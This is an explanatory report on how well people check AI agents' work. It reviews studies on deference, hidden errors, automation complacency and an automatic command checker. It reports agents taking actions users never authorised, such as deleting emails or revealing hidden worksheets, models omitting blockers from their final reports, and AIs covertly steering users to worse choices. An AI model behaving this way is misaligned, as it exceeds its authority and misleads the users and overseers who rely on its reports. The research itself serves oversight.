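Some novices had tried to check the AI's work. One asked the agent whether its work met all the requirements, and another had agents criticise each other's work. Both submitted complete solutions without noticing that their models were circular. A third kept reading the agent's output while admitting, "I don't understand it and cannot really pick out issues". In a separate exercise without AI, most participants caught most of the errors visible in the text of a flawed analysis, but almost nobody caught the ones that required comparing a claim with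 the numbers behind it.

Such a novice may catch almost no errors however long she reads, and by the cost formulas, checking then isn't worth it. In that case, she checks rarely because checking wouldn't help, not because she is lazy or inattentive. She would do better to ask a colleague for help, but the experiment didn't allow that.

Participants also had only half an hour for an assignment that job applicants had several days to complete, so anyone who stopped to understand the data was likely to leave something unfinished. Because the participants were few and all from one company, Ma and colleagues offer their results as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

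### Deferring when neither answer is wrong

A careful reviewer could have found the circular models, but some professional decisions have no correct answer, and people may let an AI settle these too. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this in a randomised trial, *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026). They asked 50 analysts with experience in causal inference, the study of what causes what, to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts used Anthropic's Claude Code and had to recommend whether to expand the programme or end it.

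*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the four choices the analysis required, along with the final recommendation. Analysts could measure success as yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs. They could compare farms by adjusting for differences in their levels or by looking at changes over time. They could assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the programme, and weight farms equally or by production. A competent analyst could defend either option for each choice. For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

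Analysts chose the agent's option over the alternative 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The trial measured deference, meaning how far people let the agent decide, rather than overreliance. Herdagdelen and colleagues note that the usual definitions of overreliance assume a correct answer. These choices didn't have one, so an analyst who followed the agent hadn't missed an error.

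Deference on small choices can still have large consequences. The agent's lean on the final recommendation shifted that recommendation by 17 percentage points, though this could be due to chance. But in an exploratory analysis, the randomly assigned leans alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The agent's lean also made analysts 23 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy that didn't fit their own estimate. That is closer to an outright mistake, but this difference could also be due to chance.

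Few analysts seemed aware of the influence. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Experts can also be influenced in this way without an AI. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which estate agents' valuations followed a manipulated asking price as closely as students' did. The students admitted the price had influenced them, but the estate agents largely denied it.

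Inattention may explain part of the deference but probably not all of it. According to the German technology site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39% of the decisions. Even if they followed the agent in all of those, they must have followed it in about 77% of the rest to reach the overall rate of 86%. The agent usually spoke first, and many analysts may not yet have had a view. But when the agent disagreed with analysts who had already taken a side, 60% of them switched.

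The trial may overstate how strongly an ordinary agent influences its users, because the researchers had instructed this one to argue for one side and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. But KIberblick reports that the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs even when the researchers didn't tell it which side to take. Many analysts who defer to the same agent could therefore reach the same conclusion and mistake their agreement for independent support.

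People also follow an AI towards worse options. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 participants rated four possible responses to a financial or emotional problem before and after consulting an AI. The researchers had designed one response to be the best and secretly instructed some of the AIs to promote an inferior one. With those AIs, the odds that people preferred the inferior response were roughly five to eight times higher, and most people still called the AIs helpful.

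### Saving effort or losing attention

People can check less because they are sensibly saving effort, or because their attention lapses even though they would want to keep checking. The maze experiments support the first explanation, since people accepted fewer wrong answers when checking was easier or paid better. The analysts' deference may also have been partly sensible, because thinking longer about two equally defensible options gains little and the agent seems to have improved the work in other respects. According to a Chinese news report on the trial, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. However, the coin flips didn't determine who used the agent, so the two groups of analysts may have differed in other ways.

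Some people stop checking even though they intend to continue. *Showing Users an Agent's Hidden Decisions Costs Effort* (2026), an AI-written article in Pipeline Mag, describes Google DeepMind's interviews with 12 users of AI agents. Ten said they watched their agents to catch errors, yet 11 had turned to other things, seven of them to their phones or social media. In the study by Ma and colleagues, seven of the 12 novices stayed less involved than they had said they would, and none stayed more involved. But their earlier answers described their usual work, and they may have delegated more because this task was unfamiliar.

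The effect of the bonus can't show which of the two readings is right. Money can also restore wandering attention, so both readings predict more checking when a correct answer pays fifty cents. People can even respond to every incentive in the right direction and still check far too little. To tell the readings apart, researchers would have to record checking directly, for example by logging which sources people open, and compare it with the amount of checking that is worth the effort.

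Suppose a check takes one minute, catches 90% of errors and saves 30 minutes each time it catches one. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, a check saves 1.35 minutes on average, which is more than it takes. If the AI is wrong 2% of the time, a check saves only 0.54 minutes, which is less than it takes. People who know these figures and want to save time should check in the first case and stop in the second. If they stop in both, or check less and less over an hour while the task stays the same, inattention or fatigue is the better explanation. People could check less over time because they lose vigilance when errors are rare, but also because they learn that the AI is more reliable than they expected. To rule out the second explanation, an experiment would need to tell participants the error rate from the start.

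Researchers could also look at which outputs people skip. People who are saving effort should skip outputs where an error is unlikely or harmless and keep checking the risky ones, while people whose minds have wandered will miss both kinds. To test whether the problem is a lack of skill instead, researchers could tell people exactly where to look. If someone still can't find the error, lack of effort or attention isn't the reason.

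Another test is to remind people to check without giving them any new information. A reminder may get people who lost focus to start checking again, but those who decided that checking isn't worth the effort have no reason to change their minds. The medical students who ignored the notice about ChatGPT's mistakes behaved more like people who had made that decision. But such notices are so common that the students may not have read it, so an unexpected reminder in the middle of a long task would be a fairer test.

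## How often do AI agents make errors that users do not see?

Whether it is sensible to stop checking an agent's work depends partly on how many hidden errors it makes, meaning errors that a user would not notice in ordinary use. Users can't count these errors, but researchers can if they have information that users normally lack, such as a correct version of the finished document or a list of actions that the user did not authorise.

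### Damage over a long chain of edits

In April 2026, Microsoft researchers presented DELEGATE-52, which tests what happens to a document when someone repeatedly has an AI edit it without looking at it between edits. They ran the test on 19 large language models. It covers 52 professional fields, including coding, crystallography and music notation.

Judging an edit normally requires an expert to prepare the correct result. The researchers avoided this by pairing each edit with an instruction that reverses it. For example, a model might split an account book into one file for each type of expense and then merge the files again. If it does both correctly, the merged book matches the original, so any difference is an error. In each run, the model made ten such round trips, or 20 edits, on a document of a few thousand words, and it was also given some irrelevant files. For each field, the researchers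 wrote a program that breaks a document into its parts, such as the ingredients and steps of a recipe, and compares their content with the original.

After 20 edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4) had corrupted an average of 25% of the content. GPT-5.4's documents scored 94.3% for similarity to the original after two edits, 79.4% after ten and 71.5% after 20. In a longer test, the score fell below 60% after 100 edits. The models corrupted long documents much more than short ones.

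Within a run, the models completed some round trips almost perfectly and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. Losses of at least ten points in one round trip accounted for about 80% of all the damage. A user who checked only the first results would have missed most of it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a loss this large in 6.5% of runs by the end of the first round trip and in 38.1% by the end of the tenth.

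Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but got it wrong. An altered figure in a complete-looking table is probably harder to notice than a missing section, although the researchers didn't test whether people would notice either.

The 25% is the share of content damaged after 20 unsupervised edits, not the share of tasks that go wrong, so it can't be used as the error rate in the cost formulas. The score also doesn't show whether a model followed its instructions. A model that ignored both instructions in a pair would return the original document and score 100%. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and points out that Python files lost less than 1% on average. It adds that commercial products can limit the damage with automatic verification and tools built for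 particular kinds of file. In the experiment, GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with general tools for running code and handling files than without them.

The figure also applies to the models of spring 2026. Current models probably do less damage, because scores on the test had already risen from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later by the researchers' count.

### Unrequested changes to office files

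Wu and Wu (2026), in a later test reported in *The Last Mile Is the File*, gave three AI products 170 editing tasks on spreadsheets, presentations and text documents. The products were WorkBuddy, Doubao and OpenAI's Codex, which ran the test's one newer model, labelled gpt-6-sol. Automatic checks tested whether the product had made the requested change and whether it had left everything else alone.

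Codex made every requested change correctly in the 50 easiest tasks, each of which involved a small change to a single file. But in eight of the 20 spreadsheet tasks, it also made a hidden worksheet visible. A user who checked the cell she had asked about would have found it correct. Whether the extra change matters depends on what the worksheet contains and who receives the file. Wu and Wu don't claim that it made the workbooks unusable.

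The 70 tasks of medium difficulty produced similar cases. Codex made all the requested changes in 49 of them but failed another check in five of those. In one task, WorkBuddy replaced a formula for an average with a fixed number, according to its operator. The number was right, so the cell will look correct until someone changes the data. In another, WorkBuddy updated a payment deadline but dropped the condition that the invoice must comply with the rules.

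On the 50 hardest tasks, which required consistent changes across three files, none of the products passed every check on any task, although they almost always delivered files that opened. This result is weaker evidence than it looks because one mismatch was enough to fail a task, the checks may have rejected acceptable alternatives, and nobody reviewed the verdicts by hand. The eight spreadsheets are stronger evidence because comparing the files before and after shows exactly what changed.

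### Actions the user did not authorise

An agent can also produce the result the user wanted but do something on the way that she never allowed. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks which emails she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list of suggestions, but it has already archived several threads and deleted a few emails, although she asked only for advice. The messages turn out to be unimportant, so the user suffers no loss.

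The researchers, mostly at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University, collected 44 documented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. For each case, they wrote down the instruction, what would count as completing it, and which actions would exceed it. They turned the cases into 44 tasks in a simulated environment, then varied the setting, the stakes or the source of temptation to create 242 more. The environment didn't block the unauthorised actions, but the agent could always complete the task without them. The agent could also consult a simulated user, who answered questions and refused requests to go beyond the instruction.

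Each of four models attempted all 286 tasks at two levels of reasoning effort in each of three harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it as an agent). The agent took at least one of the listed unauthorised actions in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort and harness. An AI judge assessed the runs. A person who labelled 100 of them without seeing the judge's verdicts agreed with it on 97.

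Whether an agent finished the task was almost unrelated to whether it had overstepped. Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.1% of the 6,327 runs they completed, so a user who looked only at the result would have accepted over 1,200 runs that went beyond what she had asked. She wouldn't always have noticed from the consequences either, because more than a third of all overstepping occurred in tasks where the unauthorised action did no direct harm to safety or privacy.

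Overall, agents overstepped about as often at high reasoning effort (19.1%) as at low effort (19.3%). In matched pairs of tasks, they overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when their environment contained malicious instructions (17.6%). Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, harness, effort and field, but they didn't control when agents asked, so asking may not be why those agents overstepped less.

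Zhang and colleagues built every task around a situation in which some agent had already overstepped, and most everyday tasks probably contain no such situation. Their claim that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them is therefore too strong. However, the researchers counted only the actions on their list and used short tasks, so agents may have overstepped in ways that they missed.

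Newer models may also do better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the 10.5% result. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour.

User complaints confirm that the problem occurs outside the laboratory. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users reported. In 7.5% of them, the agent did more than the task called for. In 4.2%, it took a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking. It asked for permission unnecessarily in only 1.2%. But users can report only the failures they notice, so these figures can't measure how many they miss.

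### Obstacles missing from the agent's report

Many users read only the agent's closing message, so they can miss problems it leaves out. Suppose a coding agent can't find a test database, skips the tests that need it, and reports that all the tests it ran passed. The statement is true, but the developer will probably think her program works.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two of the company's tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added in Codex substantially reduced these omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "Blocker Deception". The name suggests intent, but a user who relies on the model's message is misinformed whether or not the model has anything like an intention to deceive.

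The same two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. So an agent can make fewer errors of one kind but give its user less help in noticing another kind.

### How small error rates add up

An agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task, such as reading a file, editing it and running a command. If each step has the same chance e of introducing an error that the agent doesn't later correct, and errors are independent of one another, a task of n steps contains at least one error with probability

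1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

| Error rate per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 18.1% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 86.6% |
| 5% | 40.1% | 92.3% | over 99.9% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right makes at least one error in about 39% of 50-step tasks. In the worked example, the developer could skip checking only if fewer than 4.6% of tasks went wrong. If any error spoils the task, an agent that takes 50 steps per task would have to average less than one error in about 1,060 steps to stay below that limit.

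Independence between errors is a strong assumption. With a 1% error rate per step, the share of 50-step tasks containing an error could be anywhere from 1%, if all the errors fall in the same few tasks, to 50%, if no task has more than one. The DELEGATE-52 results show how far off the formula can be. The table gives the share of runs that would have had a severe loss (at least ten points) within ten round trips if losses had been independent and the risk had stayed at the rate observed in the first round trip.

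| Model | Severe loss in first round trip | Expected within ten if independent | Observed within ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.5% | 49% | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 13.7% | 77% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 78% | 55% |

The risk still grew substantially with the length of the chain, but less than the formula predicts. One likely reason is that severe losses were concentrated in certain documents. Each run used a single document throughout, and some kinds, such as Python code, were seldom damaged even after many edits. The eight spreadsheets in which Codex revealed a hidden worksheet also show clustering, since they all had the same fault.

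When errors cluster in certain tasks, fewer tasks contain errors, but the risky tasks are more likely to contain one than the average error rate suggests. Suppose half of a user's 50-step tasks never go wrong and the other half have an error rate of 2% per step. The average is still 1% per step, but only 32% of all her tasks contain an error, and 64% of the risky half do.

### What a clean record can show

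A user who does no deliberate checking will still notice some errors, because something breaks or looks odd. Her visible error rate, the share of all tasks in which she notices an error, is

visible error rate = real error rate × share of errors noticed.

If an agent gets 1% of tasks wrong and its user notices one error in ten, which is close to the detection rate in some experiments with rare errors, she will see an error in 0.1% of tasks. The chance that she sees no errors in 200 tasks is then 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. The table gives this chance for other error and detection rates.

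| Real error rate | All errors noticed | Half noticed | One in ten noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 1% | 13% | 37% | 82% |
| 5% | under 0.01% | 0.6% | 37% |

The figure of 82% appears twice because a user who notices one in ten errors from an agent that fails 1% of the time can expect to notice errors as often as a user who notices every error from an agent that fails 0.1% of the time. More experience won't help a user tell which situation she is in, because the number of errors she notices depends only on the agent's error rate multiplied by the share of errors she notices.

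A user who misses most of her agent's errors learns very little from a clean record. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the agent's error rate is 0.1% or 1%, and then sees no errors in 200 tasks. If she would have noticed every error, she should be 86% sure that the rate is 0.1%. If she would have noticed only one in ten, she should be about 54% sure, up from 50% at the start. These figures assume that she follows Bayes' rule, and people usually revise their beliefs by less than the rule implies.

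### The 3/n bound

Statisticians have a simple rule for a run of successes without a single failure. Suppose a user knows that all of n tasks were free of errors. If the real error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small error rates, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, is about 3/n. After 200 tasks known to be free of errors, the upper end is about 1.5%. The real rate may be far lower, but if it were higher than 1.5%, 200 tasks in a row without an error would have been unlikely.

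The developer in the worked example would need about 65 such tasks to conclude that the agent's error rate is below 4.6%, the level at which she can stop checking. If an uncaught error wasted 3,000 minutes instead of 300, the limit would be 0.42%, and she would need about 710 tasks.

The rule fails if "known to be free of errors" really means "no error noticed". If the user notices only a share d of the errors, a clean record limits the visible error rate, p × d, to 3/n. The real error rate could then be as high as

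3 ÷ (n × d).

If a developer notices only one in ten of an agent's errors, seeing none in 200 tasks is compatible with an error rate of up to 15%, which is far too high for her to stop checking. If she doesn't know what share of errors she notices, she can't use her record to set a useful limit on the error rate, because she might be noticing almost none. She can't work out that share from her record, because she would have to count the errors she missed.

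The developer would learn more by examining fewer results properly. Her ten-minute review catches 80% of errors, so about 80 reviews that find no errors would give her as much evidence as 65 tasks known to be error-free, and would take around 13 hours. She would have to pick the results at random, though, because finding no errors in the parts of the program she knows best would be weak evidence about the rest.

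The rule also assumes that the model and the kind of work stay the same, and that users notice errors immediately. If an agent replaces a spreadsheet formula with the correct number, the task will count as error-free this month, but the number will be wrong once the data change.

A user can also misjudge how much an agent has improved. Suppose a new version makes errors on 5% of tasks instead of 10%, but the remaining errors are subtler, so she notices 20% of them instead of 50%. She now sees errors on 1% of tasks, down from 5%, so the agent seems to make a fifth as many errors as before when it actually makes half as many. The number of errors she misses has fallen only from 5 to 4 in every 100 tasks.

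## How well do people catch rare errors?

People miss many rare errors even when the errors are in plain view and finding them is their job. In experiments, they have missed anywhere from about 10% to more than 90%, depending largely on how rare the errors were and what else people were doing.

### Watching a machine that seldom fails

The classic experiments come from aviation research. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some, and participants had to catch those themselves. The share it detected stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high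 every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability caught substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very well, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. They could evidently see the failures, and missed them because their attention was on flying. Some people in the constant group had a routine that missed many malfunctions, so the experiment shows the effect of constant reliability more than the effect of rare failures.

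In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman tested the extreme case of automation that fails only once in a session. Participants who had other tasks to do were more likely to miss the failure if it came late in the session than if it came early. A developer who answers email while her agent works is in much the same position.

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how much worse people monitor instruments when an automated aid also monitors them. In her first study, 80 students kept a moving target centred with a joystick. They also pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. Participants with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

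| Average per participant | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the six events the aid didn't announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of six | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it left out, while students without it missed 3% of those events. The students with the aid still did better overall, because it helped them with the 88 events it got right. But they would have been better off without it if the 12 events it got wrong had mattered nearly twice as much as the rest.

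On average, the students with the aid thought it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. They believed its error rate was about three times as high as it was, yet they still didn't watch the gauges closely enough. Correcting users' beliefs about an AI's error rate may therefore do little to help them catch errors.

### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers say people fail to catch a machine's errors through automation bias as well as complacency (checking too little). Automation bias is relying on a machine's advice instead of looking for information oneself. It leads to errors of omission, when someone misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, and errors of commission, when someone follows wrong advice.

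In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey explained both complacency and automation bias as effects of how people divide their attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring, as they did in the 1993 experiments. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that practice alone does not remove it. Ordinary practice with a reliable machine mostly consists of watching it succeed, which gives people more reason to turn their attention to other tasks.

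Practice that includes failures works somewhat better. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes earlier experiments in which people supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule with the help of an aid that diagnosed faults. They could check each diagnosis against the system's readings. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, between 21% and 75% of participants followed it, depending on the study, most of them without checking the readings they needed. Participants who had never seen the aid fail in training were more inclined to skip these checks.

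In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that a failure of the aid affected people more strongly than a run of good performance did. They also found that people can follow wrong advice for three reasons. Some don't open all the readings that would expose the error. Some see the contradiction and decide to believe the aid anyway. Others open the right readings but don't take in what they show, which the researchers compare to looking without seeing. Logs of which files a developer opened therefore overstate how much checking takes place, because reviewers in this last group would appear to have checked.

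### Targets that are rarely there

The participants in these studies had several things to do at once, but people also miss rare items when searching is their only task. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in pictures somewhat like airport baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), suspected that many of these misses happened because people pressed the wrong key by accident. Their 20 participants looked for a tool among pictures of toys, clothes, birds and food, and pressed one key if they saw a tool and another if they didn't. Ten of them could also press a third key to reverse their previous answer.

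| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed, no corrections allowed | Tools missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before corrections, the second group had missed 27% of the rarest tools, so participants noticed and fixed well over half of these misses. They had got used to pressing the "no tool" key and pressed it before they could stop themselves. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity doesn't raise the miss rate when people can correct their answers. But the group had ten people, so they could have failed to detect a modest effect, and the miss rate did rise from 4% to 10%.

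A user who approves a command by reflex may realise her mistake a moment later, but that helps only if she can still undo the action.

### Why rare targets are easy to miss

Haste only partly explains why people miss rare targets. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed to stop people from missing them more often than common ones. These included making people wait before answering, showing them which parts of a picture they hadn't looked at, and presenting the picture in two halves.

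Becker and colleagues describe three mechanisms that may be at work:

- People stop searching sooner. A developer who has found nothing wrong in the last 30 changes reads only the first half of the next one.
- People demand stronger evidence before they call something a target. She sees an odd line and assumes there is a good reason for it.
- People's attention is drawn less to the features of a target they don't expect. Her eyes pass over the line that deletes a folder.

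There is some evidence for each explanation. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people responded about a quarter of a second faster leading up to a miss than leading up to a hit, which fits early stopping. As tools became rarer, false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.06% of the pictures without a tool, which fits a stricter standard of evidence. For moving displays, however, *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) disputes that early stopping is the cause.

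Feedback may matter too. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found the low-prevalence effect when people learned after each picture whether they had been right, but not reliably when they didn't. Users of AI agents seldom get such feedback, which might make them less prone to the effect, but Fleck and Mitroff found it without giving any feedback.

A stricter standard of evidence can be sensible when errors are rare. Suppose a reviewer gives every command a suspicion score and blocks those above a cut-off. Safe commands have an average score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and dangerous ones have an average of 2 with the same spread. If a share p of commands is dangerous, and letting a dangerous one through costs R times as much as blocking a safe one, the cut-off with the lowest expected cost is

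1 + ½ × ln((1 − p) ÷ (p × R)).

The table shows what share of dangerous commands she would catch with this cut-off.

| Share of commands that are dangerous | Caught if both mistakes cost the same | Caught if letting danger through costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 44% |

A reviewer who catches only one rare error in ten might therefore be reading every command with care, but only if the errors are hard to tell from correct work. If dangerous commands scored 4 on average, she should catch 80% of them, even if they made up only 1% of commands and both kinds of mistake were equally bad. People who miss rare but obvious errors probably aren't checking.

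### Professionals and real work

Fleck and Mitroff doubted that their findings would apply to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 a day. They cited a 2003 laboratory study in which the rarity of disease had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy.

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this question in a working clinic. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening workload, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the session, according to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, a news report on the study. The session also differed from clinical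 work because no patient's treatment depended on it. Still, the gap is large for specialists doing their usual work.

People are also more likely to miss a rare kind of target, even when targets in general are common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items in luggage. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice with the rarest items, so unfamiliarity may account for part of the gap. Similarly, a developer who often corrects her agent's clumsy variable names could still be bad at noticing when it has exposed a password.

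Planting known targets helps people find rare ones, within limits. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in displays of which 10% contained one. They found more of the real Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that contained a T and told them afterwards where it had been, and false alarms stayed rare. In a second experiment, with two kinds of target, the benefit for a given kind depended on how often the planted targets were of that kind. Airports already use a similar system that projects images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags.

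### More automation, worse failures

In 2002, Lorenz and colleagues compared two versions of a fault-management aid, one of which carried out its own recommendations unless the operator vetoed them. Designers call this a higher degree of automation, meaning that the system does more of the work at a given stage or also covers later stages, such as choosing and carrying out an action. For example, an agent that edits files has a higher degree of automation than a chatbot that suggests edits.

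In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) argues that a higher degree of automation helps people more when it works and hurts them more when it fails. He compares it to a tree, which falls harder the taller it is. In one of his experiments, people steered a simulated robotic arm towards a target while avoiding hazards. Some steered by hand, some had a line on the screen showing the correct path, and some had an autopilot that followed the line. After hours of practice, they completed six trials in which everything worked. On the seventh, the line was wrong and led the arm into a table.

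In normal trials, people were faster and more accurate with the line than by hand, and better still with the autopilot. On the seventh trial, people with the autopilot did worst. People with only the line did little worse than those steering by hand, presumably because following the line themselves had kept their eyes on the arm.

Wickens also presents a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation, and its results point the same way. The average rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 while the automation worked and −0.34 when it broke down and people had to take over by hand, though only nine of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown. The harm seemed much greater when the automation chose the action as well as analysing the situation, with a correlation of −0.90, but that figure appears to rest on just two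 experiments, both from Manzey's laboratory.

Other results fit the pattern less well. In Lorenz's experiment, the people whose aid acted on its own coped better when it broke down completely, and they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues caution that the two versions put people under different time pressure, so the reason is unclear. In their own first experiment, 56 engineering students worked by hand or with one of three aids. Only the aid with the highest degree of automation made it harder to take over afterwards, as Wickens would expect. But complacency and automation bias appeared with all three aids, including the one that only offered a diagnosis.

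The evidence that people struggle to take over from a more capable machine is stronger than the evidence that they check it less. Taking over depends on manual skill and knowledge of the current situation, and a developer has trouble with it when her agent gets stuck halfway through a job she hasn't followed. How much she checks the agent's work determines whether she notices that anything is wrong.

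Wickens thinks designers can reduce the drop in performance when an aid fails by showing people the information the machine uses. In another of his examples, 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. When the aid first gave bad advice, those who had an extra display of the aircraft's altitudes coped much better. Like the highlighted routes in the maze experiments, the display made checking easier, because people could see at a glance whether a recommended climb would bring the aircraft close to another one.

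### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The most direct evidence about AI agents comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. In August 2026, the company announced that Claude Code would use auto mode by default on several subscription plans. In auto mode, an automatic checker reviews the actions the agent proposes and blocks those it considers dangerous, so users no longer approve each one. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change partly with an experiment comparing the checker with people.

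Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and answered approval prompts. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. They changed only the text, so nothing dangerous ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

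The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while the checker blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that the checker allowed.

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

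With so many testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points either way. The table also shows that the testers would have added little to the checker's results. The testers and the checker together would have caught 943 commands, or 89.6%. A second opinion would have been most useful on the commands that the checker missed, but testers blocked only 5% of those, compared with 15% of the commands it caught.

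Testers also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. In everyday work, where most permission prompts are probably harmless, users reject 3% of them. The testers' later rate is barely higher, so by then they may hardly have distinguished the dangerous command from the others.

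Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low overall catch rate, though, because even early in a session about five in six testers approved the command. The decline also doesn't prove that the prompts wore people out. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared, and testers who approve everything quickly get through more prompts, so a group that has seen 50 may contain more people who never read them.

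### What the testers' result leaves open

The testers had less reason to be careful than developers at work, because the code wasn't theirs and a dangerous command in a study environment couldn't destroy anything they cared about. A tester who noticed the command might have approved it for that reason. But people who know they're being evaluated usually take more care, and the commands were clearly dangerous. It is hard to say which influence was stronger, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers would catch such a command in their own projects.

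The comparison with the checker is also incomplete, because Anthropic reports how many dangerous commands each side blocked but not how many harmless ones. A checker that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands. Anthropic says that about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block, but it doesn't say how many of those blocks were mistakes.

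Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so we can't tell from the average whether all reviewers are equally careful. Everyone might have a 13.6% chance of catching any given dangerous command, or 13.6% of people might read every prompt while the rest read none. If an agent proposed ten dangerous commands to the same user, the chance that she would catch at least one would be 77% in the first case but still 13.6% in the second. In the second case, most users would never find out that their agent was dangerous.

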